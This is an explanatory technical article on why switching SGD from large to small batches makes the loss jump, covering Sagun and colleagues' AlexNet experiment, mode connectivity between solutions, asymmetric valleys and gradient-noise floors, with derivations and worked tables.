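Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used a "bare" version without momentum, batch normalisation or dropout (which switches off randomly chosen units during training). Each would have made the switch harder to interpret. With batch normalisation, going from batches of 1,000 images to batches of 32 would have changed the loss function as well as the noise. Dropout adds noise at every batch size, and momentum would have carried the last large-batch steps over into the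 small-batch part.

The experiment had two parts:

1. Sagun and colleagues trained the network with batches of 1,000 at a constant learning rate. They recorded the loss and accuracy every 100 steps, 250 times in all.
2. They continued from the final weights with batches of 32, leaving everything else unchanged, including the learning rate. They again made 250 records at intervals of 100 steps.

The two parts are equally long in steps but very different in other respects:

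| | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 1,000 | 32 |
| Steps | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Images processed, counting repeats | 25 million | 800,000 |
| Epochs | 500 | 16 |
| Epochs between records | 2 | 0.064 |
| η/B, relative to the first part | 1 | 31.25 |
| Typical gradient noise at the same weights, relative to the first part | 1 | 5.6 |

The first part gives the network ample time to fit the training data with large batches. The second adds only about 3% to the number of images processed. Frequent measurements also matter, because the first one after the switch comes after just 100 steps, or 3,200 images. With one measurement per epoch, the second part would have had 16, the first more than 1,500 steps after the switch.

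At the moment of the switch, the weights, the loss function, the learning rate and the average step stay the same, and only the noise in the steps increases. Any systematic jump in the loss must therefore come from the extra noise, whether it scatters the weights or makes the steps unstable.

The ratio η/B is a common measure of how strongly noise affects training. In the theoretical model of *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026), for instance, the part of the loss due to noise is proportional to η/B, so a switch like this one would eventually multiply that part by 31.25. Developers usually lower the ratio instead, by reducing the learning rate towards the end of training. *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) showed that they can increase the batch size instead of reducing the learning rate.

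By the same equivalence, the second part of the experiment resembles 800 steps with batches of 1,000 and a learning rate 31.25 times as high. Both cover 16 epochs, and in both the learning rate times the number of steps is 25,000η. The comparison is only rough, because raising the learning rate this much would also divide the stability limit for the full gradient, 2/η, by 31.25, while reducing the batch size does not change that limit.

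### The jump and the straight line

When the batch size fell to 32, the training and test losses jumped and the accuracy on both sets of images dropped. The test loss is not measured on the training batches, so the jump cannot be an artefact of measuring the loss on fewer training images. Training then settled, and towards the end of the second part the test accuracy was about one percentage point higher than before the switch. The first version of the paper says only that it was slightly better. Sagun and colleagues show the curves but give no figures for the height of the jump or the time it took to subside.

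Sagun and colleagues acknowledge that, up to this point, the result looked as Keskar and colleagues' explanation would predict. The loss had risen and fallen again, and the network had ended at a solution that generalised better.

They then compared the weights at the end of the first part, w₁, with those at the end of the second, w₂. They computed the loss and accuracy along the straight line through both points, extending it past each one by the distance between them. In his slides, Sagun divides the plot into three stretches: one beyond the large-batch solution, one beyond the small-batch solution, and one between the two.

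Beyond the ends, the plot seemed to confirm that the large-batch solution was the sharper one. Between the ends, Sagun and colleagues found no barrier. The weights had passed through a region of higher loss on their way from w₁ to w₂, even though a direct path with low loss was available.

The two observations fit together if the large-batch solution lies near the edge of a flat region and the small-batch solution further inside. The loss then rises quickly on one side of w₁ and stays low on the other, whereas a sharp minimum is usually pictured as steep on both sides. The steepness of the outer stretch is also not the same as sharpness in the sense of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, because the line shows the loss in only one direction and other directions may be steeper at either solution. Sagun and colleagues computed the eigenvalues in a separate experiment on handwritten digits,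 and the largest ones were larger after large-batch training.

The plot rules out a high barrier, which the jump had seemed to indicate, but not necessarily a low one. In the first version of the paper, the plot's loss axis runs up to 7 to make room for the stretches beyond the ends, so a hump of 0.05 would take up less than 1% of its height. After 500 epochs, the training loss at w₁ could well be below 0.05, so a hump that is large relative to that loss might be hard to see.

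### Missing controls

The better test accuracy is harder to interpret than the lack of a barrier. Sagun and colleagues don't describe a run that continued with batches of 1,000 after the first 25,000 steps. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the smaller batches and how much from longer training.

Further training could plausibly have helped, as it did in the experiments of Hoffer and colleagues. Sagun and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with a constant learning rate the loss kept falling very slightly, so the weights were still changing. One useful control would be another 25,000 steps with batches of 1,000, which would match the second part in steps but take 500 more epochs. Another would be 800 more steps with batches of 1,000, which would match it in images processed. If neither improved the test accuracy, the case for the smaller batches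 would be much stronger.

A third useful control would be a network trained with batches of 32 from the start. It would show how large the generalisation gap was for this network and whether the switch recovers all or only part of the advantage of small batches.

*Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) later used controls of this kind, plotting runs that switched batch size partway against runs with a constant batch size. In its experiments with ConvNeXt, an image network, on ImageNet, the loss followed a shifted copy of the curve for the new batch size after both increases and decreases. Comparing the runs this way separates the effect of the switch from what each batch size would have done anyway.

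The result could also be due to chance, since Sagun and colleagues report no repeats of the experiment with different starting weights or a different order of images. One percentage point is 100 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Keskar and colleagues trained another version of AlexNet from five starting points, and its test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.12 points with small batches and 0.42 points with large ones. A difference of one point would be fairly large by that standard, but the comparison is imperfect because their network had batch normalisation and dropout, and they compared separate runs, whereas here both measurements come from the same run.

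At a constant learning rate, the accuracy also depends on when it is measured, because noise keeps moving the weights, especially in the small-batch part. Lowering the learning rate at the end of each part would have reduced this noise and made the comparison cleaner. The one-point difference might then have grown or disappeared.

The one-point difference also may not be a generalisation gap in the strict sense, because Sagun and colleagues plot the training accuracy but do not state its value at either end. They also do not give the learning rate, so readers cannot calculate the stability limit 2/η and compare it with the curvature at the switch.

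These gaps matter less for the jump than for the accuracy. The jump came when the batch size changed and nothing else did, and a small random fluctuation would be unlikely to raise the loss and lower the accuracy on both sets of images at that moment. But a single run cannot show how the height of the jump depends on the learning rate, the batch sizes or how long training ran before the switch.

### Two readings

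Sagun and colleagues offer two interpretations, which concern different parts of the result and can both be true.

Sagun and colleagues' main explanation is that the large-batch and small-batch solutions were in the same basin. They think of the bottom of the loss as a large connected region, all of it below some level of loss, in which some points generalise better than others. Early in training, the gradients are large, and even large batches can find this region. Later, noise dominates and the weights explore the interior. They speculate that this exploration may lead to points that generalise better.

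The other interpretation explains why the loss jumped even though there was no barrier to cross. Sagun and colleagues argue that gradient noise acts mainly along the few directions in which the loss curves steeply, because the same single-example gradients largely determine both the noise and the curvature. With batches of 32, the weights swing further along these directions, which raises the loss, but they stay in the same region and eventually settle at a point in its interior.

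The experiment's design limits the evidence for a shared basin. Starting the second part from the end of the first avoids the problem of reordered units, but it also means that the second solution is the first one trained for 25,000 more steps, so the two may be close together. Sagun and colleagues do not report the distance between them. If the distance is short, the absence of a barrier is less surprising.

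Sagun and colleagues call it a "striking possibility" that other, seemingly different solutions are connected in the same way once one allows for the order of the units. In a 2019 talk, *An overview of empirical studies in NNs*, Sagun lists several later papers that found no barriers between solutions or no sign that SGD crosses any. Sagun and colleagues conclude more boldly in the 2017 paper that the generalisation gap is not caused by small batches finding a different, better and wider basin. One pair of solutions from a single run cannot establish this for networks trained with large or small batches from the start.

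## Whether the two solutions lie in one basin

If the solutions lie in separate sharp and flat basins, as Keskar and colleagues describe, the batch size affects which basin a run ends in. If they lie in a single connected region, as Sagun and colleagues describe, it affects only where in that region the run ends.

Part of the evidence for separate basins came from plots of the loss along paths through a small-batch solution x_s and a large-batch solution x_l. Keskar and colleagues computed the loss and accuracy along the line αx_l + (1 − α)x_s for α from −1 to 2, and found that the loss rose far more steeply around the large-batch solution. They saw the same along the curve sin(απ/2)x_l + cos(απ/2)x_s. But they chose both paths in advance and did not search for one with low loss, so the plots cannot show that no such path exists.

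Whether a line between two solutions crosses a barrier also depends on how the solutions were obtained. The two solutions in these plots came from separate runs, and a line between separate runs is likely to cross a barrier whatever the batch sizes. The small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times as far from their starting weights as the large-batch ones. In the switching experiment of Sagun and colleagues, one solution was the continuation of the other. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, point out that this makes the two solutions close by construction. A line between them is therefore likely to miss any barrier.

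### Why most directions are flat

The idea of one large region rests partly on the number of flat directions. To count them, let fᵢ(w) be the output of the network on example i, taken as a single number, and let ℓ(fᵢ) be a convex loss. In classification, fᵢ can be the probability of the correct label, with ℓ(f) = −log f. The gradient of the loss on this example is ℓ′(fᵢ)∇fᵢ, and differentiating again gives

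∇²ℓ(fᵢ) = ℓ″(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + ℓ′(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ

The Hessian of the training loss is the average over all n examples:

H = (1/n) Σ ℓ″(fᵢ) ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ ℓ′(fᵢ) ∇²fᵢ

This is the Gauss-Newton decomposition. Each matrix in the first sum has curvature only along its own gradient ∇fᵢ, so a direction perpendicular to all n gradients has no curvature in that sum. With m weights there are at least m − n such directions, which gives the minimum number of zero eigenvalues mentioned earlier.

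The count carries over to the full Hessian only if the second sum is small. For the squared error ½(f − y)², ℓ′ is the error f − y, so the second sum vanishes when the fit is exact. For other losses, Sagun and colleagues assume that ℓ′ and ∇²f are uncorrelated near a minimum, so that the terms nearly cancel. They have some evidence for this. For a convex loss, ℓ″ is never negative, so the first sum cannot produce negative eigenvalues and any that appear must come from the second. After long training they still found some, which means the network had not strictly reached a minimum, but these eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones.

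The number of flat directions does not determine whether two solutions lie in one basin, as a network with two weights shows. Let the output be ab for an input of 1, and let the correct output be 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². With m = 2 and n = 1, every perfect solution has one flat direction, which runs along the curve ab = 1. The Hessian's other eigenvalue is a² + b². It is 2 at (1, 1) and about 25 at (5, 0.2), so a flat solution and a sharp one lie on the same connected curve. But ab = 1 has another branch, on which both weights are negative. Any path between the branches passes through a point where a or b is zero and the loss is ½, so the two branches lie in separate basins.

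If the examples of a class have similar gradients, the first sum behaves as if it had only one term per class, which would explain why Sagun and colleagues found about as many large eigenvalues as classes in their artificial data. How closely the two numbers match depends on where one draws the line between large and small eigenvalues. For a network trained by SGD on 50 classes, three ways of drawing it gave 49, 50 and 51 large eigenvalues, but for one trained on ten classes they gave 2, 14 and 15. On 1,000 MNIST digits, going from 10 to 70 hidden units left the large eigenvalues almost unchanged and mainly added small ones.

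Sagun and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 MNIST images with batch sizes of 512 and 10, using the same learning rate and number of steps. Both solutions had the same number of large eigenvalues, but these were larger for the batch size of 512. Keskar and colleagues also found large-batch solutions to be sharper but flat in most directions, with the loss rising steeply in only about 5% of directions in their example. The two groups disagree about whether the extra sharpness means a different basin, and eigenvalues at single points cannot settle that.

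### Curved paths between separate runs

In 2018, two groups looked for low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, connected two solutions by two straight segments that meet at a point θ. They started with θ halfway between the solutions. At each step they picked a random point on the path and adjusted θ to lower the loss there.

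On the straight line between two networks of the same architecture trained on CIFAR-10, test error rose to 90% for VGG-16, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. It rose to 80% and 66% for two residual architectures, which have connections that skip layers. Along the bent paths, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant.

Draxler and colleagues placed a chain of points between two solutions and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the path, so that it could not slide into either end. Where the loss between neighbouring points was still high, they added more. They connected ten solutions for each network:

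| Network and data | Training loss at solutions | Highest on path | Test error at solutions | Highest on path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

These rises are small compared with the loss of an untrained network (2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100), but they can be large relative to the loss at the solutions, almost sixfold for DenseNet-40 and sevenfold for ResNet-56. Low barriers remain under the strict definition of a basin, although a better search might have found lower paths. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later found multi-dimensional regions of low loss joining many separately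 trained networks.

Draxler and colleagues suggest that spare capacity makes such paths possible. Suppose units A and B have to trade roles, and a spare unit C has an outgoing weight of zero. C's incoming weights can change to match B's without affecting the output. The outgoing weight can then shift gradually from B to C. B can now take over A's role in the same way, and A can then take over B's old role from C. The network computes the same function throughout. Without the spare unit, the swap may unavoidably introduce errors along the way.

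All these pairs came from runs with the same settings. Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tested pairs with different settings in *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*. Keskar had earlier proposed the separate basins. The team trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 100 in one run and 4,000 in another, leaving the other settings unchanged. Within a few epochs of adjusting the bend, they found a path on which every network had almost the same validation accuracy as the two ends. They also found such paths from the small-batch solution to networks trained with Adam, with much weaker weight decay or from larger starting weights.

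This is better evidence for a connected region than the switching experiment, because neither network was a continuation of the other. However, it covers only one architecture and one data set, and the loss might still rise slightly along a path where accuracy stays high. The existence of a path also does not mean that SGD would follow it, because the search used both solutions, whereas a training run starts from only one.

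### Copies of one network

The straight line in the switching experiment can be compared with lines between copies of a single network. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end with the data in different random orders. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the trained copies, and counted the copies as connected if the highest error was less than two percentage points above the average error of the two copies.

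When the copies split at the start (k = 0), the error along the line between them rose to the level of guessing for every network except a small one on MNIST. The copies had the same starting weights and batch size, so the random order of the data was enough to produce a high barrier. A barrier between a small-batch and a large-batch run therefore does not show that the difference in batch size caused it. To show that, Keskar and colleagues would have needed to compare their line plots with lines between pairs of small-batch solutions.

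Copies that split later had no barrier between them. ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needed 2,000 steps before the split (3% of the run), VGG-16 needed 1,000 steps (1.5%), and ResNet-50 on ImageNet needed 18 epochs (20%). Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 networks with a full-length run after the split and a restarted learning-rate schedule. The results were indistinguishable from those of the original test.

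In the switching experiment, the network had already trained for 500 epochs when the batch size changed. If AlexNet behaves like these networks, it had long passed the point after which copies trained further from the same weights stay linearly connected. In that case, the absence of a barrier is expected and provides little evidence about networks that train with different batch sizes from the start. The comparison is not exact, because Frankle and colleagues compared two copies that both kept training with the same batch size, while Sagun and colleagues compared a network with its own later state after the batch size changed.

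A loss barrier can also separate a network's weights from its own earlier weights. Gotmare and colleagues trained VGG-16 with a learning rate that repeatedly fell from 0.05 to 0.000001 and then jumped back up. On the straight line between the weights at epochs 70 and 150, each just before a jump, the training loss was much higher than at either end. They found no barrier between early and late weights in a run whose learning rate only went down. A large enough disturbance can therefore move a trained network across a straight-line barrier, but switching from B = 1,000 to B = 32 did not visibly do so. Gotmare and colleagues also found a curved path with low loss between the weights at epochs 70 and 150, and concluded that the two sets did not appear to lie in different basins.

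### Reordering the hidden units

Sagun and colleagues had speculated that other solutions might be connected once one allows for the order of the hidden units. In 2022 Entezari and colleagues made this a specific conjecture. As *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) states it, two solutions found by SGD are likely to have no barrier on the straight line between them once the units in one are suitably reordered.

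*Git Re-Basin* (2022) gave practical methods for finding such an order. One matches the units of the two networks to minimise the distance between their weights. After reordering, large residual networks from separate runs had no barrier between them, but thin networks still did. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) add in *BUMP* that this required networks 16 to 32 times the standard width and a particular kind of normalisation. Later work extended the result to batch normalisation and to networks without normalisation.

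The two-weight network above has two disconnected branches of perfect solutions, and reordering cannot connect them because there is only one hidden unit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a family of larger linear networks also has disconnected sets of perfect solutions. If each layer has two or more hidden units, however, reordering them can move a solution from one set to another, so all the solutions are connected once reordering is allowed.

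Reordering may even be unnecessary if the networks are wide enough. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025), networks halfway between two separately trained ones improved steadily with width and eventually matched the originals without any reordering. The conjecture is also ambiguous. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of "connected after reordering" and shows that the conjecture, read literally, would imply that a chain of straight lines joins the networks even before reordering.

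Transformers, the networks behind language models, have further symmetries. For example, one can rotate the vectors that pass between layers and undo the rotation in the weights applied to them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) allowed for such changes as well as reordering. They found straight lines with low or no barriers between separately trained models, both for GPT-2 language models and for image transformers.

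Zhang, Kim and colleagues applied this method in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) to GPT-2 models with about 30 million weights, using five text datasets. They trained the models with AdamW or with Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. Straight lines between models trained with the same optimiser still had barriers of 0.18 to 0.45 in validation loss. A path with one bend reduced these to between 0.01 and 0.06. A bent path also joined an AdamW model (loss 3.51) to a Muon model (loss 3.48), and the loss never exceeded 3.55 at the points they reported along it.

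These results make it much less likely that changing the batch size puts wide networks in separate basins, since even a change of optimiser left only a slight rise in loss. In small networks, however, the training method can determine the basin. Zhang and colleagues also construct a data set for a network with two hidden units on which AdamW and Muon lead to disconnected sets of perfect solutions. With squared error, any path from one set to the other reaches a loss of at least ½.

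### Asymmetric valleys

Even if the two solutions lie in one connected region, that does not explain why their test accuracy differs. He, Huang and Yuan (2019) propose in *Asymmetric Valleys* that the difference depends on where in the region each solution lies. They trained a newer network, PreResNet-164, on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs with B = 128 and then for 80 epochs with B = 32, which is about 78,000 steps followed by 125,000. The switch roughly doubled the typical gradient noise.

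The small-batch solution had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy than the large-batch one, and the loss had no bump along the straight line between them. The loss rose more slowly in random directions around the small-batch solution, so that solution appeared to lie in a wider minimum. He et al. call this an illusion because both solutions were in the same basin.

Their explanation is that a valley can be steep on one side and gentle on the other. They call a direction asymmetric if, over some range of distances from the minimum, the slope is below p on the gentle side and more than c times p on the steep side, with c greater than 1. In one direction for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the slope was below 0.2 on the gentle side and above 1.5 on the steep side, at distances between 1.2 and 2.5.

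A valley with a single weight w shows why this matters. Suppose that the training loss is zero at w = 0, rises by 0.1 per unit to the right and by 1 per unit to the left. The test loss has the same shape, but its minimum lies at either +1 or −1, with equal probability. The expected test loss then depends on w as follows:

| w | Training loss | Test loss, minimum at +1 | Test loss, minimum at −1 | Average test loss |
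|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.325 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The best position is w = 1, on the gentle side, although the training loss is higher there than at 0. Between 0 and 1, moving right lowers the test loss by cp per unit if the test minimum is at +1 and raises it by p per unit if the minimum is at −1. On average, the test loss falls by (c − 1)p/2 per unit, which is 0.45 here. He and colleagues prove a version of this for many dimensions, assuming that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss and that the shift is equally likely to go either way. In one direction for ResNet-110, shifting the test curve by 0.4 made it match the training curve closely.

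In a symmetric valley, c is 1 and the gain disappears. Stronger noise would still keep the weights away from the minimum, which would lower training accuracy but would not be expected to improve test accuracy. Worse training accuracy together with better test accuracy therefore fits an asymmetric valley better.

SGD also tends to spend more time on the gentle side. In the example, a step with η = 1 moves the weight by 1 on the steep side but only by 0.1 on the gentle side, so a weight that lands at w = 1 needs about ten steps to return to the minimum. He and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the slopes and the noise, the weights lie on the gentle side on average. This supports their account of small batches only indirectly, because the proof is about an average over many steps and a training run normally keeps only the last weights.

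Their averaging experiments are more direct. They averaged the weights of ResNet-164 over the course of training on CIFAR-100, then continued from the average by SGD with a small learning rate. Training accuracy rose from 97.48% to 99.12%, but test accuracy fell from 80.69% to 76.56%. Again, there was no bump between the two solutions. On two other networks, test accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.8 points. Further training within one basin can therefore improve the fit while worsening generalisation.

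Kiss and colleagues found that position along the line between separately trained networks had a smaller effect. For ResNet-20 networks 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way from one network towards a reordered copy of another raised test accuracy by 0.18 points on average. Moving the same distance in a random direction did not raise accuracy, and moving towards the other network without reordering it lowered accuracy slightly.

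The switch from B = 128 to B = 32 is weaker evidence for the asymmetric-valley explanation than the averaging experiments are. He and colleagues do not compare it with another 80 epochs at B = 128, so longer training might account for some of the gain, as it might in the 2017 experiment. B = 128 is also within the range that Keskar and colleagues count as small.

The explanation also may not apply to the 2017 network. According to He and colleagues, batch normalisation seems to be a major cause of asymmetric valleys, and the AlexNet of Sagun and colleagues did not use it. Still, an asymmetric valley would produce the lopsided loss seen around the large-batch solution in that experiment. However, the plot followed the direction from the large-batch solution to the weights that small-batch training reached, rather than a random direction.

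## Why the loss and the error jump: noise and examples near the boundary

The loss rose as soon as Sagun and colleagues cut the batch size from 1,000 to 32, which a shared basin does not explain. They suggested that stronger noise makes the weights swing back and forth across the steep directions of the loss. We can calculate how far and how quickly this would raise the loss using a single parabola.

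### The noise floor of a parabola

Suppose that the loss along one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature, and that the gradients of single examples have variance σ² in that direction. The batch gradient is then hw + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ²/B. One step of SGD gives

w ← (1 − ηh)w − ηε

The first term pulls the weight towards the minimum and the second moves it at random. The noise of a new batch does not depend on where the weight already is, so the variances of the two terms add. If V is the variance of w over many repetitions of the run, each step changes it to

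V ← (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B

For ηh between 0 and 2, V settles at the value that makes both sides equal. Since 1 − (1 − ηh)² = ηh(2 − ηh), this value is

V = ησ² / (Bh(2 − ηh))

The average loss is ½hV above the minimum, so the noise floor is

½hV = ησ² / (2B(2 − ηh))

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes*, model a whole network by summing this formula over many directions. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* contains an equivalent result for one direction. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) proves the version for many weights. The proof requires the noise to have a finite, steady covariance, but not a normal distribution.

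The floor is inversely proportional to the batch size, so reducing the batch size from 1,000 to 32 multiplies the floor by 31.25. With η = 0.1 and 500 directions that each have h = 1 and σ² = 1, the excess loss rises from about 0.013 to 0.41. The weights hardly move, since their typical displacement along each direction grows only from 0.007 to 0.04.

After t steps, the share of the rise still to come is (1 − ηh)²ᵗ. For h = 1 this is 0.81ᵗ, which falls below 5% after 15 steps. Flatter directions take longer:

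| Curvature h | Share of rise after 15 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 87% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 18% | 95% |

Sagun and colleagues recorded the loss every 100 steps. In this example, the loss along the steep directions would finish rising between two measurements, so the curve would look vertical. The flattest directions would still be adjusting more than a thousand steps later.

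In a perfectly flat direction nothing pulls the weight back, and V grows without limit, by η²σ²/B at every step. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) derives both this growth and the limited spread in steep directions from one formula. It also reports both in image and language networks, where the weights stayed within a limited range in steep directions and kept spreading in nearly flat ones. Noise therefore produces an abrupt jump in the loss, followed by a slow drift of the weights.

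The test loss should jump too. The random displacements average out to zero, so any slope of the test loss at the training minimum has no effect on average. The average rise is therefore ½h′V, where h′ is the curvature of the test loss. If the training and test losses have similar curvature, they rise by similar amounts, even though only the training steps are noisy.

Averaging the weights over recent steps cancels much of their swinging, so it can be used to check for a noise floor. Zhang, Li and colleagues work out the effect for a running average that keeps a fraction γ of its old value at each step. With γ = 0.99 and the numbers above, averaging reduces the excess loss at B = 32 from 0.41 to 0.036. They also tested averaging on two small image networks. As expected, it let SGD reach its target accuracy on the training set in fewer steps at small batch sizes, and the advantage shrank as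 the batches grew. Nobody seems to have tried this on the switching experiment. If the jump was a noise floor, averaging the weights after the switch should remove most of it.

### Why the noise lies in the steep directions

So far we have assumed that σ² is the same in every direction. A flat direction then eventually adds about as much to the loss as a steep one, because the floor ησ²/(2B(2 − ηh)) hardly depends on h when ηh is small. Steep directions would have a special role only if the noise were linked to curvature.

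The link comes from the gradients of the single examples. In a problem with two classes, let z be the network's score in favour of the correct label, and let p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability it gives that label. The loss −log p has the first derivative −(1 − p) and the second derivative p(1 − p) with respect to z. Each example therefore contributes

(1 − p)² ∇z∇zᵀ to the gradient noise, and

p(1 − p) ∇z∇zᵀ to the curvature

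The first expression does not subtract the mean gradient, which is small late in training. The second is the example's term in the first sum of the Gauss-Newton decomposition. Both contain the matrix ∇z∇zᵀ, so an example adds noise along the same direction in which it adds curvature.

The sizes also match if the network's probabilities are right. If the network gives label A a probability q on a group of similar examples, and a share q of them really are A, the average factor for the noise is q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q². This equals q(1 − q), the factor for the curvature. The covariance C of the single-example gradients is then approximately the Hessian H. Zhang, Li and colleagues found close agreement between the two in a trained convolutional network and moderate agreement in a trained transformer.

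If σ² = h, a direction with h = 0.01 adds only about a hundredth as much to the noise floor as one with h = 1. The jump then comes almost entirely from the steep directions, which is why it is abrupt.

The alignment has a large effect on the excess loss. Suppose the network in the example has a million weights and only its 500 steep directions have any curvature. If the same total noise were spread evenly over all the weights, each steep direction would have a two-thousandth of its former noise variance, and the excess loss at B = 32 would be 0.0002 instead of 0.41.

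Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, made this comparison in real networks. They trained a small network with 11,330 weights on 1,000 correctly labelled clothing images from Fashion-MNIST and 200 with random labels. After 3,000 steps of full gradient descent, it classified all of them correctly and had almost no training loss. The curvature was very uneven, with the 140th eigenvalue of the Hessian already down to about 1% of the first. From these weights they continued at the same learning rate with different kinds of noise:

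| Continuation | Where the noise acts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 20 | As the batches determine | Moved to a flatter, better solution |
| GD plus noise | 20 main directions of the SGD noise | Same |
| GD plus noise | 20 steepest directions of the loss | Same |
| GD plus noise | Steepest direction only | Same |
| GD plus noise | All directions equally | Stayed near the start |
| GD plus noise | Each weight separately, with its own SGD variance | Stayed near the start |

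The artificial noise had the same total strength as SGD noise, so the difference must come from the directions of the noise. Uniform noise did not match SGD at any of the several strengths tested. Zhu and colleagues obtained similar results with a larger network, VGG-11, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They chose VGG-11 because it works reasonably well without batch normalisation.

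Zhu and colleagues describe these results as escapes from sharp minima. In a constructed example with two weights and two separate minima, the weights did move from one basin to another. But in the networks, they measured accuracy and the rise in loss under small random disturbances, neither of which can distinguish crossing a barrier from moving within one basin. Their measure of "escaping efficiency" is the expected rise in loss from the minimum, which is ½η² tr(HC)/B for the first step. Noise raises the loss by the same amount on a parabola with a single minimum. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that noise acts through the steep directions, but they do not show whether the networks moved between separate basins.

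### When every example fits exactly

The derivation assumes that the gradients of individual examples still differ at the minimum. If the network fits every example exactly, these gradients are all zero, so σ² = 0 at every batch size, and both the additive noise and the noise floor vanish.

*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) uses this point to argue against assuming that C equals H, since the curvature does not normally vanish at such a minimum. It finds that in many cases the noise is proportional to the loss. Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, also limit C ≈ H to cases where the network's probabilities roughly match the data, and note that the approximation fails when the network fits noiseless targets exactly.

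With cross-entropy the fit is never exact, but the noise shrinks faster than the curvature as the fit improves. At p = 0.99 the noise factor (1 − p)² is 0.0001 and the curvature factor p(1 − p) is 0.0099. If all examples were fitted this well, σ² would be about 0.01h, and the jump in the example would go from 0.00013 to 0.0041.

Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that the noise floor can be absent. If some linear classifier can separate the data without error, SGD with a fixed, sufficiently small learning rate drives a linear classifier's loss to zero. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, and its training loss approached zero without levelling off. Lowering the learning rate only slowed the decrease, whereas if there had been a noise floor, it would have lowered that floor.

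The AlexNet of Sagun and colleagues had trained for 500 epochs before the switch, so it may have been close to this state. Since they do not state its training loss, readers cannot tell whether σ² was large enough for a visible jump. A measurement just before the switch would have helped. If the weights have settled at their floor for B = 1,000, the first step at B = 32 should raise the average loss by

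½η² tr(HC) (1/32 − 1/1,000)

If the loss rises much more over the following steps than the floor formula allows, that would mean additive noise is not the main cause. Noise that grows with distance from the minimum can still make the steps unstable, even if it is zero at the minimum.

### The later fall in loss

On a parabola with fixed h and σ², the average loss rises to its new floor and stays there. Sagun and colleagues saw it rise and then fall, with the batch size and learning rate unchanged. So the curvature, the differences between the examples' gradients, or the loss at the bottom of the valley must have changed. Ordinary progress along the valley is unlikely to have caused a marked fall, because the average step was no larger than before the switch and that progress had already almost stopped after 500 epochs.

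Noise can move the weights to flatter places. In the valley ½(1 + x²)y² used earlier, the curvature in the y direction is h = 1 + x². If y fluctuates around zero with variance V, the average loss is ½(1 + x²)V. This has a slope of xV along the valley, although the valley floor is level. The noise in y therefore pushes x slowly towards zero, where the curvature is lowest.

Suppose that large-batch training has ended at x = 2, where h = 5, and that the noise in y has variance σ² = h, with η = 0.1:

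| Time | Batch size | Curvature | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the switch | 1,000 | 5 | 0.00017 |
| 3 steps after | 32 | 5 | 0.0051 |
| About 3,700 steps after | 32 | 2 | 0.0017 |
| 25,000 steps after | 32 | About 1 | 0.0008 |

After the switch to B = 32, the loss jumps thirtyfold within three steps and then slowly falls most of the way back, even though the loss surface has no barrier. At B = 1,000, moving from x = 2 to x = 1 would have taken about 117,000 steps, so the large-batch part of the run would not have reached x = 1 before the switch. The loss stays nearly five times as high as before the switch because even the flattest point has a higher noise floor at B = 32.

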